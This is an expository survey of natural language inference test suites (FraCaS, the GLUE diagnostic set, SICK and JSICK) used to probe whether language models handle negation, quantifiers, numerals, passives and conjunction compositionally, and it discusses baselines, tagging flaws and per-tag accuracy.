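# Testing whether language models compose meaning: inference datasets tagged for negation, quantifiers, numerals, passives and conjunction

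## What an inference test asks and what composing meaning requires

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how the truth of one sentence bears on the truth of another. Researchers use it to test language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and translation systems, because it replaces a vague question (does the model understand this sentence?) with one that has a short, markable answer. Each test item is a pair of sentences. The reader takes the premise as true, judges the hypothesis against it, and picks one of three labels. Take the premise "Mara ate two pears after lunch":

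- "Mara ate a pear" must then be true, so the label is entailment.
- "Mara ate nothing after lunch" cannot be true, so the label is contradiction.
- "Mara was still hungry after lunch" may be true or false, so the label is neutral.

Dataset makers settle on one label per pair, the gold label, and score a model by how often its answers match. The label can depend on which sentence comes first. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a collection of language-understanding tests, labels the pairs in its hand-made diagnostic set in both directions. For example, "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" leaves open whether the speaker has ever seen a hummingbird, while "I have never seen a hummingbird" entails the longer sentence. Some datasets merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, "not entailment", which makes guessing easier and hides which mistake a model made.

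Some datasets also have linguistic tags for constructions that a pair contains, such as a negation, a numeral or a passive verb. Researchers can use these tags to sort a model's errors by construction. They hope to find out whether the model builds the meaning of a sentence from its parts or reaches the label some other way.

"Entailment" has two definitions. For a logician, a premise entails a hypothesis if no possible situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false. Much NLI work uses a looser definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is most likely true. Strict entailments usually meet the looser definition too, but many inferences that meet the looser one are not strict entailments. For example, Wang and colleagues count it as an entailment, under the heading of common sense, that a man who sees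 his barber every week gets his hair cut every week. This isn't a strict entailment, because he might go there only to talk. A model can get that pair right by knowing about barbers and paying little attention to grammar, so the most useful pairs for studying composition are those where the two definitions agree and world knowledge doesn't help.

### Compositionality and systematicity

The principle of compositionality holds that a phrase's meaning is "a function of the meanings of its parts" and of how they are combined syntactically. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) cites this wording from the linguist Barbara Partee. The usual argument for the principle goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who reasoned around 1914 that people can understand sentences they have never heard because they construct the sense out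 of parts that correspond to words.

Richard Montague gave the idea a mathematical form in 1970, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) sets it out as follows. Let $F$ be a rule of syntax that builds a larger expression from the expressions $e_1,\dots,e_k$, and let $m$ be the function that gives each expression its meaning. Then $m$ is compositional if every such $F$ has a matching operation $G$ on meanings, with

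$$m(F(e_1,\dots,e_k)) = G(m(e_1),\dots,m(e_k)).$$

Suppose $F$ turns "Mara slept" into "Mara did not sleep". The matching $G$ takes a meaning that is true in some situations and returns one that is true in exactly the others. The same $G$ must also turn the meaning of "The committee met" into the meaning of "The committee did not meet". An NLI test can partly check for this consistency, since a model that has the operation should apply it whichever sentence is negated.

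On its own, though, the principle of compositionality is weak. Wlodek Zadrozny proved in 1994 that any assignment of meanings can be made compositional by substituting sufficiently contrived new "meanings" from which the old ones are recoverable. Asking whether a model "is compositional" therefore means little unless the researcher specifies the parts and the rules. The tags and sentence templates of an NLI dataset matter because they commit the researcher to particular parts ("not", "every", "and") and to a view of what each one contributes. English also has idioms, such as "kicked the bucket", whose meanings people don't work out from the individual words.

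Systematicity is the ability to handle new combinations of parts that one can already handle in other combinations. Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic argument about it in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They observed that no native speaker of English knows how to say that John loves the girl but not that the girl loves John. Someone who had memorised a phrase book, however, might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

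They then applied the point to inference, with an argument that comes close to specifying an NLI test. Anyone who can infer P from "P and Q and R" should be able to infer P from "P and Q", because both inferences use the same operation, detaching a conjunct. They objected that a neural network of the day could make both inferences, but nothing in its architecture ruled out making one without the other, so the theory didn't explain why it should make both.

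Compositionality and systematicity often occur together, but neither guarantees the other. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, retell the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's example of a machine that assembles sentences from words with fixed meanings, but whose program allows "John loves Mary" and forbids "Mary loves John". The machine composes but is not systematic. For the opposite case, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A system could store all four in a list, each with its meaning, and handle every combination without composing any of them.

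No list could cover English. But a test set built from a handful of templates and a small vocabulary may be closer to the four-sentence language than to English, in which case a high score on it is weak evidence of composition. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Nefdt and Potts (2024) distinguish process compositionality, which requires a system to perform the computations of a compositional analysis, from outcome compositionality, which requires only that its inputs and outputs look as if it did. They think large language models achieve process compositionality in at least some instances.

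Vegner and colleagues draw a similar line between systematic behaviour and systematic representations, and point out that the inference from one to the other can fail both ways. A model may pass by some shortcut the test's designer overlooked. It may also fail despite having well-structured representations, because a later stage of processing makes no use of them. Even as tests of behaviour, some demand much more than others, and for this they borrow three levels from Robert Hadley's work of 1994:

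- Weak systematicity covers new combinations in which every word keeps a grammatical position it already had in training.
- Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses, provided that each clause has a familiar structure and its words have already filled the same positions in simple sentences.
- Strong systematicity covers words in positions they never occupied in training, embedded clauses included.

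Handling "dog" as an object after seeing it only as a subject is harder for a model than handling a new subject–object pairing.

Researchers still dispute whether today's networks meet the 1988 challenge. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a transformer (the standard architecture of current language models) that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to learn small artificial languages. It struggled with rules that differed only slightly from those in its training data, and behaved unsystematically on many problems that resembled its training data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) presents the evidence from large language models as more positive, describing the remaining gap between networks and people as "smaller than ever before". These conclusions concern different models, so they conflict less than the titles suggest. Neither establishes how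 a model handles "not" and "every" in an English sentence.

### Scope and monotonicity

The scope of an operator such as "not" or "every" is the part of the sentence it applies to. "Mara, who did not eat, slept" and "Mara, who ate, did not sleep" use almost the same words, but the first entails "Mara slept" and the second contradicts it, because "not" applies to eating in the first and sleeping in the second. A model that detects "not" without working out its scope has no principled way to tell the two sentences apart.

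When a sentence has two operators, its meaning can depend on which one applies to the other. "Every guest did not eat" has two readings. If "not" takes scope over "every", at least one guest did not eat, and the hypothesis "Some guest ate" is neutral. If "every" takes scope over "not", no guest ate, and the same hypothesis is a contradiction.

Monotonicity concerns what happens when one term replaces another inside a sentence. An upward position lets a more general term replace a more specific one and keeps the sentence true. A downward position allows the opposite replacement, from general to specific. Some positions allow neither. Quantifiers such as "every" have two positions to consider, the noun and the verb phrase, and the two need not match:

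| Quantifier | Noun position | Verb-phrase position |
|---|---|---|
| every | Downward: "Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked" | Upward: "Every dog barked loudly" entails "Every dog barked" |
| some | Upward: "Some poodle barked" entails "Some dog barked" | Upward: "Some dog barked loudly" entails "Some dog barked" |
| no | Downward: "No dog barked" entails "No poodle barked" | Downward: "No dog barked" entails "No dog barked loudly" |
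| exactly one | Neither: "Exactly one dog barked" and "Exactly one poodle barked" do not entail each other | Neither: "Exactly one dog barked" and "Exactly one dog barked loudly" do not entail each other |

In the last row, the inference fails in both directions. If exactly one poodle barked, a terrier may have barked too, so it doesn't follow that exactly one dog barked. If exactly one dog barked, it may have been a terrier rather than a poodle.

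Monotonicity is attractive as a test of composition because operators change the direction of entailment for everything in their scope. "Every dog barked" entails "Every poodle barked", but putting "not" in front of "every" reverses the direction in both of its positions, so "Not every poodle barked" entails "Not every dog barked". A second negation would reverse them again. To get such pairs right consistently, a model must combine the fact that poodles are dogs with the direction set by the surrounding structure. A model that uses only the word meanings, and answers "entailment" whenever a general word replaces a specific one, will do well on "some" and badly on "no".

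The constructions that dataset makers tag most often affect inference in different ways. Negation reverses the truth of whatever lies in its scope. Quantifiers specify how much of one set falls within another, and so determine which terms a reader can replace with broader or narrower ones. Numerals add arithmetic, so having had more than two drinks entails having had more than one. Passives rearrange the sentence but keep the roles, so "I saw him" and "He was seen by me" entail each other. A reader can normally drop either half of a conjunction, but not in phrases such as "nine minutes and nine seconds", where neither half gives the full duration.

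### Two kinds of model and two baselines

Results in this field come from two kinds of model, and the same score can mean different things for each. A fine-tuned encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is first trained on large amounts of text to fill in missing words. Researchers then train it on labelled inference pairs, often hundreds of thousands of them, to read a premise and a hypothesis together and output one of the three labels. A prompted model is a generative language model, the kind used in chatbots. It receives the two sentences with an instruction and gives the label in words, without further training on the task.

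The encoder could have learned its training set's conventions, including bad ones, so an error may reflect the pairs it was trained on. A prompted model has to work out what "entailment" means from the instruction. If it applies the strict definition to a dataset that used the loose one, it will lose marks for correct reasoning. It may also have seen the test items in its training text.

For either kind, a score needs to be compared with what a model could get without doing the task. The simplest baseline is a program that always gives the most common label. Yanaka and Mineshima (2022), in *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, report that 61.7% of the test pairs in JSICK, their tagged Japanese translation of the English dataset SICK, are neutral. Answering "neutral" every time therefore scores 61.7% on JSICK, and it scores 56.7% on SICK's own test set.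 Some real systems score no higher than this kind of baseline. On one of the GLUE tasks, about 65% of the test items are labelled "not entailment". Nine of the seventeen systems on the leaderboard in Wang and colleagues' paper scored 65.1% on that task, and none scored higher.

The baseline accuracy from always guessing the most common label also varies by tag. In the GLUE diagnostic set, 49.3% of the pairs tagged for predicate-argument structure (who did what to whom) are entailments, while the most common label among the logic pairs, neutral, covers only 37.6%. A program that always guessed the most common label in each category would score almost twelve points higher on argument structure than on logic. Wang and colleagues therefore advise comparing models within a category, not comparing scores across categories, and they report a correlation measure instead of accuracy.

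The other comparison is the hypothesis-only baseline, a model that is given only the hypothesis, not the premise. It cannot be doing inference, so if it scores higher than always guessing the most common label, the hypotheses must contain clues to the answer. For example, if the people who wrote a dataset's contradictions often added "not", a model could learn that "not" means contradiction and appear skilled at negation without learning how negation affects meaning. Wang and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on the hypotheses of two large NLI datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, and ran them on the diagnostic pairs. They scored 32.7% and 36.4%, below the 42% that always answering "entailment" would have scored, so the clues in those two datasets do not carry over to the diagnostic set. The result is less informative about clues specific to the diagnostic set, since neither classifier was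 trained on it. A hypothesis-only model also cannot detect shortcuts that involve both sentences, such as counting the words they share.

Researchers have therefore studied composition with several kinds of evidence. A tagged corpus shows which constructions a dataset covers and where a model's errors are concentrated, though a tag alone does not prove that the construction caused the error. Several human judgements per pair show whether people agree on a single correct label. Minimal contrasts, items that differ in a single controlled respect, let researchers attribute a change of label to that difference. Keeping some combinations out of training tests whether a model extends familiar parts to new arrangements, which is systematicity as far as behaviour can show it. To test whether the model does this by composing, experimenters replace part of its internal state on one input with its state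 on another, and check whether the answer changes as a compositional account predicts.

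## Test suites written by hand, one phenomenon at a time

A linguist who writes both sentences of a pair can make them differ in one respect and leave out anything that calls for outside knowledge. In FraCaS, a test suite from 1996, "Some delegates finished the survey on time" entails "Some delegates finished the survey". But "No delegate finished the report on time" does not entail "No delegate finished the report", because some delegates may have finished it late. Both hypotheses drop "on time", so the different labels must come from "some" and "no". (The change from "survey" to "report" is unlikely to matter.) A model that answers "entailment" to both has probably learned that a sentence stays true when a phrase is dropped, but not that "no" can make the shorter sentence false.

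### FraCaS

The FraCaS suite takes its name from the Framework for Computational Semantics, a European Commission project that ran from 1993 to 1996. According to *Textual Inference in Portuguese* (Avais, de Paiva and Real, 2026), the project's members wanted a common set of examples for comparing theories of meaning. The suite has 346 problems, each of which originally consisted of one or more premises and a question, with the answer "Yes", "No" or "Don't know". Of these, 192 have a single premise, and one has five.

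In *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*, MacCartney later put the problems into a machine-readable file and rewrote the questions as declarative hypotheses, which brought them close to the NLI format. He had to change a key word in twelve problems. For example, "Did any delegate finish the report on time?" became "Some delegate finished the report on time", because "any" doesn't work in a plain statement.

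MacCartney counted 180 answers of "Yes", 94 of "Don't know" and 31 of "No". The other 41 are missing or more complicated than these three labels, such as "Yes, on one reading". One problem gives the premise "Few great tenors are poor" and the question of whether there are great tenors who are poor, and its 1996 answer is "Not many". MacCartney used his own judgment to convert such answers into standard labels, and marked this one as undefined.

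One of the quantifier problems shows how much the authors controlled. It has three premises:

- Few committee members are from southern Europe.
- All committee members are people.
- All people who are from Portugal are from southern Europe.

The question is whether there are few committee members from Portugal, and the answer is "Yes". By the second and third premises, every member from Portugal is also from southern Europe. Since the first premise is that few members are from southern Europe, few can be from Portugal. A companion problem swaps the two places, so that few members are from Portugal and the question is whether few are from southern Europe. The answer is then "Don't know", because there could be many Spaniards on the committee. The premises include the geography, so a model doesn't need to know where Portugal is.

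Even here the label depends on how one interprets "few". A reader who takes it to mean "some, but not many" could reasonably refuse to answer "Yes", because there might be no Portuguese members at all.

*Natural Logic for Textual Inference* (MacCartney and Manning, 2007) reported the first scores of any system on FraCaS. Its program, NatLog, is designed to compose meaning. It finds a series of small edits that turns the premise into the hypothesis, classifies the effect of each edit using the monotonicity of its position, and combines the effects into one answer. For example, to get from "An Irishman won a Nobel prize" to "An Irishman won the Nobel prize for literature", NatLog replaces "a" with "the", which it treats as leaving the meaning unchanged, and inserts "for literature". The insertion makes the hypothesis more specific than the premise, so NatLog answers "unknown".

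They left out the problems with several premises and those without a usable hypothesis or answer, which left 183.

| FraCaS section | Problems in the suite | Problems NatLog attempted | NatLog's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 | 44 | 84.1% |
| Plurals | 33 | 24 | 41.7% |
| Anaphora (pronouns and what they refer to) | 28 | 6 | 50.0% |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | 55 | 25 | 28.0% |
| Adjectives | 23 | 15 | 60.0% |
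| Comparatives | 31 | 16 | 68.8% |
| Time | 75 | 36 | 61.1% |
| Verbs | 8 | 8 | 62.5% |
| Attitudes ("believe", "see") | 13 | 9 | 55.6% |
| All | 346 | 183 | 59.6% |

Always answering "yes" would have scored 55.7% on the same 183 problems, so NatLog's overall result is barely better than no analysis. A low score on a suite like this can come from missing or wrong meanings as well as from a failure to combine them, so it doesn't show that NatLog fails to compose. The program had a method for combining meanings, but it didn't try to model ellipsis, and it assumed that a "former student" is a student because it treated "former" as a modifier that can be dropped.

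The 84.1% also calls for some caution, because MacCartney and Manning concentrated their development on the sections where they expected NatLog to do well. They say the results are not a proper evaluation on unseen data.

### Breaking found sentences into steps

FraCaS premises average 11 words and read like textbook examples. Premises taken from news text are about three times as long and usually relate to their hypotheses through several phenomena at once. In *Building Textual Entailment Specialized Data Sets*, Bentivogli, Cabrio and colleagues (2010) proposed a way to derive single-phenomenon pairs from such material, starting with pairs from RTE-5, the dataset for the fifth in a series of public entailment contests. An annotator listed the phenomena that bore on each pair's label. For each phenomenon, the annotator then stated a general rule, applied only that rule to the premise, and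 judged whether the premise entailed the result.

One premise begins "British writer Doris Lessing, recipient of the 2007 Nobel Prize in Literature", and its hypothesis is "Doris Lessing won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2007". The annotators found four steps:

- **Argument realisation:** "the 2007 Nobel Prize" becomes "the Nobel Prize in 2007".
- **Apposition:** "Doris Lessing, recipient of the prize" becomes "Doris Lessing is the recipient of the prize".
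- **Verbalisation:** "is the recipient of" becomes "received".
- **Synonymy:** "received" becomes "won".

All four steps preserve truth, so the whole pair is an entailment. In another pair, Felipe Calderon is "Mexico's new president" in the premise and "the outgoing President of Mexico" in the hypothesis. Two of the three steps between them rearrange the grammar and preserve truth. The third replaces "new" with "outgoing", which produces the contradiction. If a model gets this pair wrong, its developers could test it on each step separately to see whether the grammar or the adjective caused the error.

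This also allows a direct test of composition, since a model that handled every Lessing step but failed the original pair would be unable to combine the steps. Bentivogli and colleagues, however, studied whether annotators could do the work and ran no models.

They tried it on 90 pairs, 30 with each label, and obtained 206 single-phenomenon pairs. Only one of these isolates negation, five isolate coordination, six isolate the switch between active and passive, and 40 depend on general background knowledge. At that rate, all 1,200 pairs in RTE-5 would yield about a dozen negation pairs, although one case is a poor basis for an estimate. Ordinary news text seems to be an inefficient source of tests for the constructions that interest semanticists.

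Entailments also made up 158 of the 206 examples. The researchers tried to create more negative examples by breaking the rules, which gave sentences such as "Doris Lessing receipted the 2007 Nobel Prize". They found this slow and difficult, and annotators often disagreed. Even on the original pairs, two annotators with linguistic training chose the same set of phenomena in only 58 of 90 cases. When partial overlap was counted, their agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 means identical sets. So how a pair is divided into steps depends partly on the analyst.

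### The GLUE diagnostic set

For GLUE's diagnostic set, Wang and colleagues combined features of both approaches. They chose the phenomena first, roughly following FraCaS. Then they looked for sentences in news, Reddit, Wikipedia and academic papers that they could easily adapt to show each phenomenon, and edited each sentence in two ways to make a pair. They kept the edits small so that the two sentences shared most of their words and structure. They labelled each of the roughly 550 pairs in both directions, which gave about 1,100 test items.

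The tags fall into four broad categories with 33 finer tags:

- **Lexical semantics** has seven, including morphological negation (as in "unhappy") and quantifiers.
- **Predicate-argument structure** has twelve, including active/passive, relative clauses and coordination scope.
- **Logic** has twelve, including negation, double negation, numbers, conjunction, disjunction and three kinds of monotonicity.
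- **Knowledge** has two, world knowledge and common sense.

An item can have tags from several categories. In a survey of diagnostic datasets, AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi (2025) count 1,440 category marks on 1,104 items. An error on an item with two marks could come from either phenomenon, so the set isolates phenomena less strictly than its small edits suggest. Each finer tag averages just over forty marks, which makes scores for single tags unstable.

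The correlation measure that Wang and colleagues report instead of accuracy is called $R_3$, and it allows for the uneven mix of labels (42% entailment, 35% neutral, 23% contradiction). Let $s$ be the number of items and $c$ the number a model gets right. For each label $k$, let $t_k$ be the number of items with that gold label and $p_k$ the number of times the model gives it. Then

$$R_3 = \frac{c\,s-\sum_k p_k t_k}{\sqrt{\left(s^2-\sum_k p_k^2\right)\left(s^2-\sum_k t_k^2\right)}}.$$

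The sum in the numerator removes the credit a model would get by assigning its labels at random. A perfect model scores 1, random answers score about 0, and systematically wrong answers score below 0. If a model always gives the same label, the fraction is 0/0, which by convention counts as 0. Published scores are usually multiplied by 100.

The pairs built on "Everyone has a set of principles to live by" show how little the wording has to change to produce all three labels. AL Jallad and colleagues reprint five of them. Every sentence ends in the same words, apart from the change of verb form after "Susan doesn't":

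| Premise begins | Hypothesis begins | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has | Someone has | Entailment |
| Someone has | Everyone has | Neutral |
| Everyone has | No one has | Contradiction |
| No one has | Everyone has | Contradiction |
| Everyone has | Susan doesn't have | Contradiction |

If everyone has principles, then someone does, provided that people exist. Logicians don't take that for granted, but MacCartney and Manning point out that most people readily infer "someone is hungry" from "everyone is hungry". The reversed pair is neutral, because if one person has principles, the rest may or may not. "No one" contradicts "everyone" in either order. The Susan pair needs one more step, from everyone to a particular person.

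A model would get four of the five pairs right by answering "contradiction" whenever a negative word appears and "entailment" otherwise. This crude rule would fail only on the pair from "someone" to "everyone", which is a good reason to label both directions.

The models of 2018, recurrent networks that predate BERT, appear to have relied on such cues. Wang and colleagues tested them with classifiers trained on MultiNLI, and the best overall score was 28. Six language researchers averaged 80 on a sample of 100 items. For a model that gives the three labels in the same proportions as the gold labels, a score of 28 corresponds to about 53% correct and 80 to about 87%.

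The model with the best overall score reached 85 on universal quantification ("all", "every") and −3 on downward monotonicity. These results are hard to reconcile if the model had learned what "every" means, because "every" creates a downward position. Wang and colleagues examined the examples and found that spotting words such as "all" was often enough to answer the universal items correctly. On the downward items, models that used attention (a mechanism for comparing the words of the two sentences) detected when a word had disappeared or become more general, but they predicted entailment in the wrong direction. This pattern is better evidence against composition than the low overall score, because it shows a specific rule that works in upward positions and fails in downward ones.

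### Prompted models on FraCaS

English FraCaS scores from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find for prompted models, but two groups have tested such models on translations. For *COLE*, a collection of French language tests, Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) gave 95 models a French FraCaS with instructions but no worked examples. The best, GPT-4o-mini, scored 66.27%. None of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did better. Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that such models still struggle with structured logical reasoning.

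The score is a weak basis for that conclusion. About 12% of the original problems have no simple answer, so even a perfect semanticist might lose marks on them, but could still score near 88%. It's also odd that a small model from 2024 came first. On other tasks in the same collection, many models, including Claude Opus 4, scored zero for exact answers because they rephrased text that they should have copied. Some of the FraCaS errors may also come from how models responded to the prompt. Beauchemin and colleagues consider it highly probable that models were exposed to the public test data, which would raise scores instead. The newest models in the comparison date from the summer and autumn of 2025, so the result provides little evidence about what models can do at the end of 2026.

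In August 2025, Avais and colleagues gave seven FraCaS problems in Portuguese to three free chatbots, ten times each. ChatGPT's most frequent answer was right for six of the seven. The problem it missed has two premises: every Canadian resident can travel freely within Europe, and every Canadian resident is a resident of North America. The question is whether every resident of North America can travel freely within Europe. The premises leave this open, but ChatGPT answered "no" all ten times. "No" may well be true in the real world, and it's also a natural way to say that a conclusion doesn't follow.

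Another problem asks whether all Europeans have the right to live in Europe, which its premises also leave open. ChatGPT answered "unknown" six times and "yes" four times. A second chatbot, Evaristo, never answered "unknown" in seventy attempts. Misread quantifiers could explain these errors, but outside knowledge or a misunderstanding of the "unknown" label would explain them just as well.

### No agreed list of phenomena

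Comparing results across suites is difficult because their authors divide up language differently. AL Jallad and colleagues found no standard set of phenomena and no convention for naming them. The same construction can be a main category in one suite, a minor tag in the next and absent from a third:

| Construction | FraCaS | Bentivogli and colleagues | GLUE diagnostic set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | No section of its own | Syntactic | Logic; lexical semantics for forms like "unhappy" |
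| Quantifiers | A main section | Only "quantity", under reasoning | Lexical semantics and logic |
| Conjunction | Under plurals | Syntactic | Logic; predicate-argument structure for its scope |
| Active/passive | No section of its own | Syntactic | Predicate-argument structure |
| Ellipsis | A main section | Discourse; also reasoning | Predicate-argument structure |

The Arabic diagnostic set in the ALUE benchmark has 1,147 pairs and largely follows GLUE, but makes quantification a main category. The Chinese set in the CLUE benchmark has nine categories, including separate ones for negation and double negation, and no finer tags. The Japanese suite JSeM builds on FraCaS, adds constructions specific to Japanese and marks the type of each inference.

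The same label can mean different things in different test suites. AL Jallad and colleagues describe downward monotonicity as deduction and upward monotonicity as induction. Calling upward monotonicity induction is a mistake, since "I have a cat" strictly entails "I have a pet". A reader who sees a model described as "weak on logic" therefore needs to look at the test items before drawing any conclusion.

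Total scores also depend on choices about how many problems to write for each phenomenon and which sections to count. FraCaS has ten times as many problems about quantifiers as about verbs, a ratio that isn't based on how often people use either. NatLog's accuracy was 59.6% on all the problems it attempted but 76% on the three sections its developers considered applicable. The anaphora section was so small that one answer changed NatLog's score on it by almost 17 points.

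The problems are also not independent of one another. Three FraCaS problems about Europeans' right to travel are identical except that they use "every", "all" and "each". They amount to little more than one problem as a sample of English, but they are more useful as a test of systematicity, because a model that can draw the inference with "every" should also draw it with "all" and "each". A percentage for the whole section doesn't show whether it does. Reliably failing one of the three while passing the others is good evidence that a model lacks a general rule. A model that passes all three may have the rule, or it may have learned three similar sentences.

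## Tagging a whole corpus: how SICK and JSICK were built

Hand-written suites have few problems for each construction. NatLog's score on anaphora, for example, came from only six problems. Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, built a much larger dataset by rewriting ordinary captions according to rules. SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge) has about 10,000 English sentence pairs. Yanaka and Mineshima later translated it into Japanese as JSICK and used a program to tag the pairs for nine constructions. With these tags, researchers can report, for example, that a model answers 93.9% of negation pairs correctly. How well that figure measures a model's handling of negation depends on how the pairs were written and tagged.

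### From captions to sentence pairs

Marelli and colleagues wanted to test compositional distributional semantic models. These models represent each word as a list of numbers, based on the contexts where the word tends to appear, and combine the lists to represent a whole sentence.

They simplified the captions, used rules to produce variants of each one, and then paired the sentences up. Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets and models, hosts a copy of JSICK that includes the English sentences and many of the captions, so it is possible to follow these steps for a single photograph:

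| Step | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Original caption | Three Asian kids dance while a man looks on |
| Simplified | Three Asian kids are dancing and a man is looking |
| Negation added | Three Asian kids are dancing and there is no man looking |
| Words rearranged | An Asian man is dancing and three kids are looking |
| Adjective added | Three Asian kids are dancing and a serious man is looking |

Other rules produce passives and change quantifiers. For example, "A man with a jersey is dunking the ball" becomes "The ball is being dunked by a man with a jersey", and "Several people are in front of a colorful building" becomes "Nobody is in front of the colorful building".

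Some pairs match a simplified sentence with one of its variants. Others match it with a sentence from a different caption of the same photograph, here "The children of a family play while they wait". The simplified sentence and its negated variant form a contradiction, while the simplified and rearranged sentences are neutral. The rearranged variants are especially useful for studying composition because they keep nearly all the words of the original, so a model that only compares vocabulary can't distinguish them from paraphrases.

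Marelli and colleagues left out names, idioms and the clipped style of headlines because the models they wanted to test weren't meant to account for these. If a model fails on a pair that involves a name, or a fact about the world such as what people do at a barber's, the cause may be missing knowledge rather than how the model combines words. These exclusions narrow the range of sentences. Nearly all of them describe something visible, in the present tense, so there is little about beliefs, possibilities or the past.

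SICK still requires knowledge of word meanings. In one pair, a woman is lying on a blanket "on a boulder" in the premise and "on a rock" in the hypothesis. The sentences are otherwise identical, and the English label is entailment. To predict that label, a model needs to know that boulders are rocks, but it doesn't have to handle any difference in grammar.

Each pair also has a score from 1 to 5 for how closely related the two sentences are. This score is a poor test of composition. Bestgen (2014), in *CECL*, proposed a baseline that compares individual words without composing them, and it beat several other baselines by a wide margin. The example of the dancing children shows why that's possible. JSICK's annotators scored the simplified sentence 4 with both its negated variant and its rearranged variant, although the first pair is a contradiction and the second is neutral.

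### Translating the sentences

JSICK has 6,077 distinct sentences in 9,927 pairs, so each sentence appears in more than three pairs on average. An expert translator worked through the sentences as an alphabetical list without seeing the labels, and so couldn't adjust the wording of a sentence to suit a pair's label. Bilingual speakers checked the translations, and native speakers relabelled every pair because translation can change the correct label.

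The guidelines were to write natural Japanese that kept the negations, passives and quantifiers of the English. Japanese has no articles, so the translator marked the subject with the particle *ga* where the English had "a", and with *wa* where it had "the". The translator added a plural suffix to the Japanese word for "men" but not to the word for "shrimps", where it would have sounded unnatural.

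Translating the sentences one at a time made the two sentences in pair 55 identical in Japanese. The English pair goes from "Three boys are jumping in the leaves" to "Three kids are jumping in the leaves", but the translator used the word for boys in both. The English pair tests whether a model can infer "kids" from "boys", while the Japanese pair only requires it to recognise that a sentence entails itself.

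### What the tags record

The nine tags cover numerals, negation, quantification, passives, anaphora, conjunction, disjunction, modals and additive particles (words like "also"). Yanaka and Mineshima assigned them with Janome, a program that splits Japanese text into words and identifies their parts of speech. If either sentence contains a pattern on the list for a construction, the pair gets that tag. Write $T(s)$ for the set of tags whose patterns occur in a sentence $s$. The tags of a pair with premise $A$ and hypothesis $B$ are then

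$$T(A,B)=T(A)\cup T(B).$$

This rule doesn't compare the two sentences or use the label, so swapping the sentences doesn't change the tags, even when it changes the label. For example, "Two young women are sparring" entails "Two women are sparring", but the second doesn't entail the first. Both orders get a numeral tag, although "two" doesn't affect the label in either case.

Pair 5862 has three tags: quantification, numeral and conjunction. Its premise is "Two women are dancing and singing in front of a crowd", and its hypothesis is the same except that "many people" replaces "a crowd". The label is entailment. Small changes to the pair show what that label depends on:

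- **Numeral:** Replacing "two" with "three" in both sentences leaves the label unchanged.
- **Conjunction:** Deleting "and singing" from both sentences also leaves it unchanged.
- **Quantification:** Replacing "many people" with "few people" would remove the entailment, so "many" does matter.
- **No tag:** Replacing "a crowd" with "a mirror" would make the pair neutral, but all three tags would remain.

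The label depends on whether a crowd consists of many people, which is as much about the meaning of "crowd" as about quantifiers. If a model got this pair wrong, the error would also lower its scores on numerals and conjunction.

In pair 352, one of the tagged constructions, the negation "no", does decide the answer. The premise is that no dog is chasing another or holding a stick in its mouth, and the hypothesis is that a dog is doing both. The tags are numeral, disjunction and negation, and the label is contradiction. Changing "or" to "and" in the premise would not change the label, because the premise would still rule out a dog doing both.

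These are presence tags, and even as records of what is present they contain errors. The first 100 training pairs and Hugging Face's listing of almost 100 later ones include several kinds:

- **Numerals:** Japanese often expresses "nobody" as "not even one person". Partly for this reason, 35 of the 45 negation pairs in these two runs also have a numeral tag.
- **Disjunction:** The particle *ka* can mean "or", but it also forms part of the words for "some", "someone" and "something". All 11 disjunction tags come from words of this kind, and none from an actual "or".
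- **Conjunction:** The particle *to* can mean "and" or "with", so a man kick boxing "with a trainer" gets a conjunction tag. In Hugging Face's data the adverb "absently" triggers the same tag, because its Japanese form ends in *to*. The very first training pair has "and" in both English sentences but no conjunction tag, because the Japanese joins the clauses through the form of the verb.
- **Anaphora:** Janome found the word *soko* ("there") inside a verb that means "fail to hit", so three pairs about missing a baseball have an anaphora tag.

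These runs aren't a random sample, and pair 352's disjunction tag does come from a real "or". But anyone studying how a model handles "or" should read the pairs before relying on the disjunction tag.

### Accuracy by tag

Yanaka and Mineshima fine-tuned several encoders on JSICK. The best, a Japanese version of RoBERTa-large, classified 90.3% of the 4,927 test pairs correctly.

For a rough idea of which differences between tags mean anything, each score needs a standard error. If a model gets a proportion $p$ of $n$ pairs right, this is

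$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The last column of the table has the scores of the same encoder after training on a different dataset, JSNLI.

| Tag | Test pairs | Accuracy after JSICK training | Standard error, in points | Accuracy after JSNLI training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 1,140 | 93.9% | 0.7 | 49.5% |
| Numeral | 1,513 | 92.7% | 0.7 | 50.2% |
| Quantification | 744 | 91.7% | 1.0 | 51.3% |
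| Conjunction | 640 | 91.6% | 1.1 | 56.2% |
| Modal | 69 | 91.3% | 3.4 | 60.9% |
| Passive | 695 | 91.1% | 1.1 | 60.0% |
| Disjunction | 428 | 90.0% | 1.5 | 49.3% |
| Anaphora | 700 | 89.7% | 1.1 | 53.1% |
| Additive particle | 13 | 84.6% | 10.0 | 53.8% |
| All pairs | 4,927 | 90.3% | 0.4 | 53.8% |

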